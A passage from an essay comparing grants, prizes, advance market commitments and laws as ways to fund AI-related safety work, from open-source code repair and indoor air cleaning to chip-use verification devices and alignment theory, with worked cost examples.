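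Britain has made a much larger pull commitment for AI chips, though it funds computing power rather than safety. In June 2026, the UK government announced in *A decisive shift to power British AI* a £150 million AMC for new chips that run trained AI models faster than the best existing hardware. A separate £120 million programme sensibly complements the AMC by paying companies to design and test such chips.

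A smaller British scheme combines push and pull funding for security work. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes contracts that start-ups compete for, with payment up front where appropriate. One of the first four competitions is for tools that test the security of AI agents.

### Five questions for a funder

A funder who wants to choose between these mechanisms can start with five questions:

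1. Can the sponsor specify success in advance? If not, a fixed-target prize or an AMC has nothing to pay for, and somebody has to use judgement, either before the work (a grant) or after it (retroactive funding).
2. Can someone check the result? "No data centre can hide a training run" is a clear specification, but a sponsor could easily pay for a device that only appears to meet it.
3. Who knows which approach is promising? Grants suit cases where experts know, and quadratic funding suits cases where users do. A prize is most useful when the answer may come from somebody the sponsor has never heard of.
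4. Can the solvers finance themselves until they succeed? If they can't, a prize or an AMC needs grants beside it.
5. Will anyone buy the result? If buyers are waiting, paying for the invention may be enough. If they would buy only at a lower price, an AMC can make up the difference. If nobody would take the product even at cost, the sponsor needs a permanent public buyer or a law.

The answers differ a lot between four kinds of work:

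| | Repairing open-source software | Cleaner indoor air | Devices that verify chip use | Alignment theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specify success? | Mostly | Yes for clean air, less so for fewer infections | Partly | Rarely |
| Check the result? | Tests and a maintainer's review | Laboratory tests and large trials | Only by trying to defeat it | Proofs yes, relevance no |
| Who knows what is promising? | Maintainers | Engineers and health researchers | A few dozen specialists | A small research field |
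| Can solvers self-finance? | Companies yes, volunteers no | Established manufacturers yes | Mostly no | No |
| Will anyone buy it? | Users expect it free | Too few building owners | Hardly anyone without a law or treaty | No |
| Best fit | Contracts with maintainers | Grants for trials, then purchase subsidies | Grants and a staged contest | Expert grants |

### Paying for repairs

DARPA's contest paid for tools that find and fix software flaws, but maintainers are now short of time. Most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects are still unpatched, so another prize for finding flaws would add to the backlog.

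The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes two large projects in a 2026 report on automated AI research. Operation Patchlight would spend three years giving the defenders of critical infrastructure free computing and AI security tools, and would coordinate work between AI companies and the people who maintain the code. The Great Refactor would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old open-source code into Rust before 2030. Many serious flaws arise because older languages let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and Rust prevents most of these flaws. IFP suggests that a dedicated non-profit could run the translation. Paying for the work this way would be push funding.

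Translation would also suit payment by results. A sponsor could pay a fixed sum for each library once the new version passes the old one's tests and the maintainers adopt it. Paying for each repaired flaw is riskier, because a contributor could profit by planting flaws or splitting one repair into ten. In both cases, the maintainers should get part of the money because they check the work.

Quadratic funding has a smaller role here. It works for tools that people know they use, such as those in the Ethereum security round. But a hospital rarely knows which libraries are inside the software it bought, and few people would donate to an obscure library, even if thousands of products depend on it. A sponsor could reserve a pool for such libraries, but the experts who drew up the list could just as easily divide the money themselves, and they wouldn't have to check for fake donors.

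Help for poorly funded defenders is also starting to come as goods and services instead of money. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, beginning with essential services in the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes this as AI tools, training and technical aid. These may be very useful to a water company, but they don't pay volunteers to review patches.

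### Cleaner air and stockpiled drugs

Two of the newer ways to clean indoor air are far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs, and glycol vapours, which inactivate germs in the air. A laboratory can measure how quickly either one clears germs from a room. It is harder to find out whether they prevent infections in schools and offices. That needs large trials, which IFP wants the US health department to fund.

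Grants suit this step because trial results are a public good. A lamp manufacturer that paid for a trial would also prove that its competitors' lamps work. Glycols are cheap, common chemicals, so their sellers have even less chance of earning back the cost of a trial. A prize for the best air cleaner would be premature because the judges would have to guess how much a given reduction in germs matters.

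IFP would then use the results to update the ventilation industry's standard for controlling airborne infection, and give building owners incentives to install the equipment. Suppose a system costs $2,000, saves the owner $1,200 in sick leave and is worth $3,000 to visitors and the people they would otherwise infect. A subsidy of just over $800 would persuade the owner to buy it. If a quarter of subsidised owners would have bought a system anyway, each additional system costs the sponsor about $1,070, still far less than the $3,000 benefit to others.

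An AMC fits drugs better than air cleaners. IFP recommends that BARDA, the US agency that develops medical countermeasures, make advance purchase commitments for broad-spectrum antivirals, which would work against many viruses. The government would be almost the only buyer, and in an emergency it would be under pressure to force the price down, so companies have good reason to fear hold-up. The hard part is writing the specification, because BARDA can require a drug to work against known viruses but wants protection against one that nobody has seen. A copayment would do little to screen out useless drugs, because patients would not need the antivirals until an outbreak.

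### Can a prize test a lie detector?

Governments or companies that agree to limit dangerous AI training will want to check that the others comply. One method is to meter a data centre's power supply, because training draws power in large, coordinated peaks, while running a finished model draws less power and draws it more evenly. IFP also describes secure mechanisms inside chips, random checks that rerun a small part of the work, and a trusted AI inspector that answers one question about a rival's systems and then wipes its memory.

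None of these methods is mature. IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on the subject, and considers it "too far from commercialization for industry to solve on its own." IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy that would give grants, share hardware and run two kinds of contest.

The first kind is a simple prize for a precise problem, such as making cryptographic proofs of AI workloads faster. According to IFP, the ZPrize contests paid over $4 million to speed up a similar type of cryptography, and average improvements by category ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold. All the entries are open source. Faster proofs are a good target for a prize because a computer can time the result, but they are only one component of a system that verifies an agreement.

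The second kind would test whole systems. Judges would pick a few teams and give each a budget and a small cluster of AI chips. The teams would make mock agreements, for example to run models but not train them, and win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken it.

This is a clever answer to the problem of checking, because a verification device can be trusted only if it has survived strong attacks. Early evidence suggests that it may be trivial to tell training from ordinary use when nobody is hiding anything, so a prize for only telling them apart would achieve very little. The upfront budgets are also necessary, because a single rack of advanced AI hardware can cost over $3 million and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions, which few specialists could risk on a prize. But IFP admits that no mock contest can match the attacks a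 powerful state would mount against a real agreement. Intelligence agencies would still need to test a winning device.

American law already lets federal agencies run prize contests with private money. A philanthropist could therefore pay for the prizes while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, oversees the judging. Companies that sell AI chips could also donate, but the law forbids agencies from giving donors special consideration.

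### A $200 million promise

Delaney has suggested promising to buy a set number of verification devices, though IFP doesn't propose an AMC for them. Suppose a device costs $60 million to develop and has a 30% chance of working, and the sponsor wants 20,000 units. A risk-neutral firm will try only if its expected profit from sales covers the $60 million. A working device must therefore earn $200 million ($60 million ÷ 0.3) above manufacturing costs, or $10,000 a unit. The sponsor pledges this $200 million but has only a 30% chance of paying it, so its expected payment is $60 million.

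The firm also has to believe that the sponsor will pay. If D is the development cost, p the chance of success and q the firm's estimate of the chance that the sponsor keeps the promise, the sponsor has to pledge

D ÷ (p × q).

The last column below shows what a sponsor who is certain to pay should expect to spend:

| Chance of success | Firm's trust in the sponsor | Margin per unit | Pledge | Honest sponsor's expected payment |
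|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | $5,000 | $100 million | $60 million |
| 30% | 100% | $10,000 | $200 million | $60 million |
| 15% | 100% | $20,000 | $400 million | $60 million |
| 30% | 75% | $13,333 | $267 million | $80 million |
| 30% | 50% | $20,000 | $400 million | $120 million |
| 15% | 50% | $40,000 | $800 million | $120 million |

A lower chance of success requires a bigger pledge but doesn't raise its expected cost, as long as the sponsor and the firm agree on that chance. If the sponsor assumes 30% and the firm knows the true figure is 15%, the firm ignores the $200 million offer and the sponsor loses time. If the firm knows it is 60%, the sponsor pays, on average, twice what was needed.

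If a firm only half trusts an honest sponsor to pay, the sponsor expects to spend $120 million for the same chance of success that a $60 million grant would have bought. Putting the money in a separate account beforehand would remove most of the doubt, but the sponsor couldn't spend it on anything else in the meantime.

Grants can reduce the waste. Suppose the sponsor pays $40 million of the development cost and the firm risks the other $20 million. With full trust, the pledge falls to $67 million and the expected total stays at $60 million. With half trust, the pledge is $133 million and the expected total is $80 million instead of $120 million. The sponsor bears more of the loss if the device fails, but the firm still has $20 million of its own at stake.

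Uncertain demand also raises the price. If the sponsor pays only for units that data centres order, and the firm thinks 20,000 orders and 5,000 orders are equally likely, it will need a margin of $16,000 per unit. The sponsor could avoid this by guaranteeing the purchase, but it would risk owning thousands of devices that nobody installs.

That risk is serious. The example assumes that data centres will pay what the device costs to make. If it costs $5,000 to make and they refuse, the sponsor has to pledge another $100 million. An operator who wants to hide a training run will not install the device even if it is free. Britain's AMC for chips is much easier to design, because engineers can measure a chip's speed and the government will use the chips itself. An AMC for verification devices makes sense only after a prototype has survived serious attacks and a law or treaty looks likely to require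 such devices.

### The case for expert grants

Alignment theory does badly on almost every question, but it is becoming better suited to prizes. Resolution argues that AI systems can now make real progress on theory, and that theorists have more ways to check their work than researchers who aim for high test scores. A computer can verify a formal proof, so a sponsor could offer prizes for particular theorems and pay without a panel of judges. But only people who know the field can choose theorems that matter and judge whether their assumptions describe real AI systems, and that judgement will account for more of the value as proofs become easier to produce.

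The main argument for expert grants is that experts can fund a promising question before anyone knows what an answer would look like. Under quadratic funding, donors would have to judge the value of work that most of them can't follow. The earlier alignment prizes rewarded a few months' work when researchers needed several years' salary. An advance market commitment would have no product to buy.

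Grants can also be fast. Resolution had a confirmed grant six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient, while the vaccine pilot took about six years to get from proposal to first contract. Experts can decide quickly without missing much information when they already know most of the people in a field, as they could in verification.

But expert judgement is scarce. FAR.AI, a research organisation with $12 million to give away, says in *Grantmaking* that it can consider only researchers nominated by established experts, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more. The Uppsala laboratory that won the antibiotic prize would not have been nominated under such a system.

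Grant-makers can also concentrate their money on one organisation. Britain's AI Security Institute has announced 60 alignment grants from a £27 million programme, while Coefficient gave more than four times as much to Resolution, which was about a month old. A large team with plenty of computing power may achieve things that 60 small ones can't, and Resolution will pass some of the money on to outside researchers. However, Coefficient has no contract that withholds payment for poor results, so if Resolution's approach is wrong, Coefficient will have to notice and be willing to stop funding it.

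For alignment theory, the weaknesses of grants don't outweigh their advantages, because the alternatives need a target that nobody can specify. The argument for grants is much weaker for rewriting a software library in Rust or speeding up a proof, because a sponsor can check the result and doesn't need to know in advance who will produce it.

### Will the money arrive in time?

Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028, and IFP estimates that AI's abilities in cyberattack and defence double roughly every five months. At that rate, a four-year commitment signed in 2027 would span nearly ten doublings. By the time the sponsor pays for the product, it could be obsolete, or the need for it could have arisen and passed.

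AI could also make the product much cheaper to develop. If the cost of the verification device fell from $60 million to $10 million and the odds stayed at 30%, the $200 million pledge would offer six times what a firm needed. A sponsor could reduce the risk of overpaying by lowering the margin each year on a published schedule, which would also reward early delivery. A specification that describes the result, such as detecting hidden training, would stay relevant longer than one that names a type of chip.

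The objection is strong for software and weaker for pandemic defence. IFP argues that information and practical know-how are the main limits on biological attacks, while manufacturing and physical infrastructure are the main limits on defence. AI can supply knowledge much faster than physical capacity. Factories, drug stockpiles and clean air in millions of buildings will take years whatever happens to AI, so slow commitments for them are worth making early.

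Grants suit research that needs to start now. Small prizes also suit urgent work, because a sponsor can launch them in weeks and they are open to teams that have only just become capable of winning with the help of an AI system.

### Funders with a stake in the outcome

The OpenAI Foundation is helping society withstand OpenAI's technology, but its wealth depends on the company. When OpenAI restructured, the Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, and OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* said the stake would gain value as the company succeeded. A rule that reduced the company's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation $1.3 billion, ten times its first resilience grants.

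This gives the Foundation a reason to prefer air filters and patching tools to work that might slow OpenAI down, such as verifying limits on training. There is no evidence that it has chosen grants this way, and Zaremba's priorities include independent institutions that evaluate AI models, whose findings could embarrass OpenAI. But such a bias would mostly show up as proposals that never received funding, which outsiders can't see.

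Other funding has similar ties. Anthropic helps to fund the AI Security Institute's alignment grants, and Resolution expects large donations to follow Anthropic's stock market flotation. Gifts in kind, such as model credits, also make the recipient dependent on the supplier. A biosecurity laboratory that builds its methods around one company's models will find it harder to criticise that company. The credits probably cost the company less than their face value.

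Prizes and AMCs limit this problem somewhat. Once the sponsor has published the rules and appointed independent judges, it can't easily withhold payment from a winner it dislikes, whereas a grantmaker can exercise its preferences with every award. But a sponsor with a conflict of interest still decides what a prize or a quadratic funding round is for. A donor who wanted to be trusted could give the money to an independent body and have no say in its choices.

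### When safety work helps capabilities

In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) calls the discovery of software vulnerabilities a dual-use capability and expects more such capabilities to follow. Alignment research can have a similar side effect. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer in some ways, but it is also easier to sell, which brings in money to build a stronger one.

Charitable funding adds less when the work has a large commercial side benefit, because AI companies have their own reasons to pay for it. Funders can avoid some of the danger and save money by choosing work that no company would profit from. For example, rewriting old code in Rust helps attackers very little, and air filters don't help AI developers at all. A method for making AI agents complete long tasks without mistakes is a much worse use of charitable money, even if the applicant describes it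 as safety work.

A contest can increase the risk it is meant to reduce if its rules require winners to publish everything. DARPA's open-source condition was reasonable for patching tools, but the same condition on a prize for breaking verification devices would make public a list of ways to cheat on a treaty. Sponsors could instead give the attacks to the devices' developers first and publish them after a delay. Grant-makers can adjust more easily, since they can discuss publication with a team when an unexpected danger appears.

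### Rules that create buyers

A law can create demand without any subsidy. The Chip Security Act, a bill that IFP wants Congress to pass, would require AI chips to have location verification to make them harder to smuggle. Chipmakers would then have to buy or develop the technology. IFP also supports a bill that would require DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers.

Requiring the hypothetical verification device by law looks cheap. If each rack needs one device, the $10,000 margin and $5,000 manufacturing cost come to $15,000, or 0.5% of the price of a $3 million rack. Operators could easily afford that, so the sponsor's $200 million pledge would be unnecessary, though society would still bear the cost.

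But legislators can't sensibly require a device that doesn't exist, and a firm has little reason to develop one for a law that may never pass. A firm that puts the chance of the law at 50% needs the same $20,000 margin as it would from a sponsor it thought was 50% likely to pay. Public money for a prototype can break this deadlock. Once the law passes, one company might own the only approved device and charge whatever it likes. A funder that pays for development could require the company to license the design or accept a maximum price.

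Liability works through the courts instead. In the earlier example of a possible breach, a $100,000 security fix wasn't worth buying for the firm because most of the savings would have gone to other people. If the firm expected a court to make it compensate those people for a breach, it would have reason to buy the fix.

Courts can do this only when they can trace the harm and the firm can afford to pay. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and a firm that expects to go bankrupt in a disaster has little reason to spend more to prevent a worse one. Liability could also do damage if it fell on the wrong people. A volunteer who maintains a free library would probably stop if every hospital using it could sue, so the companies that sell products built on the library should bear the cost.
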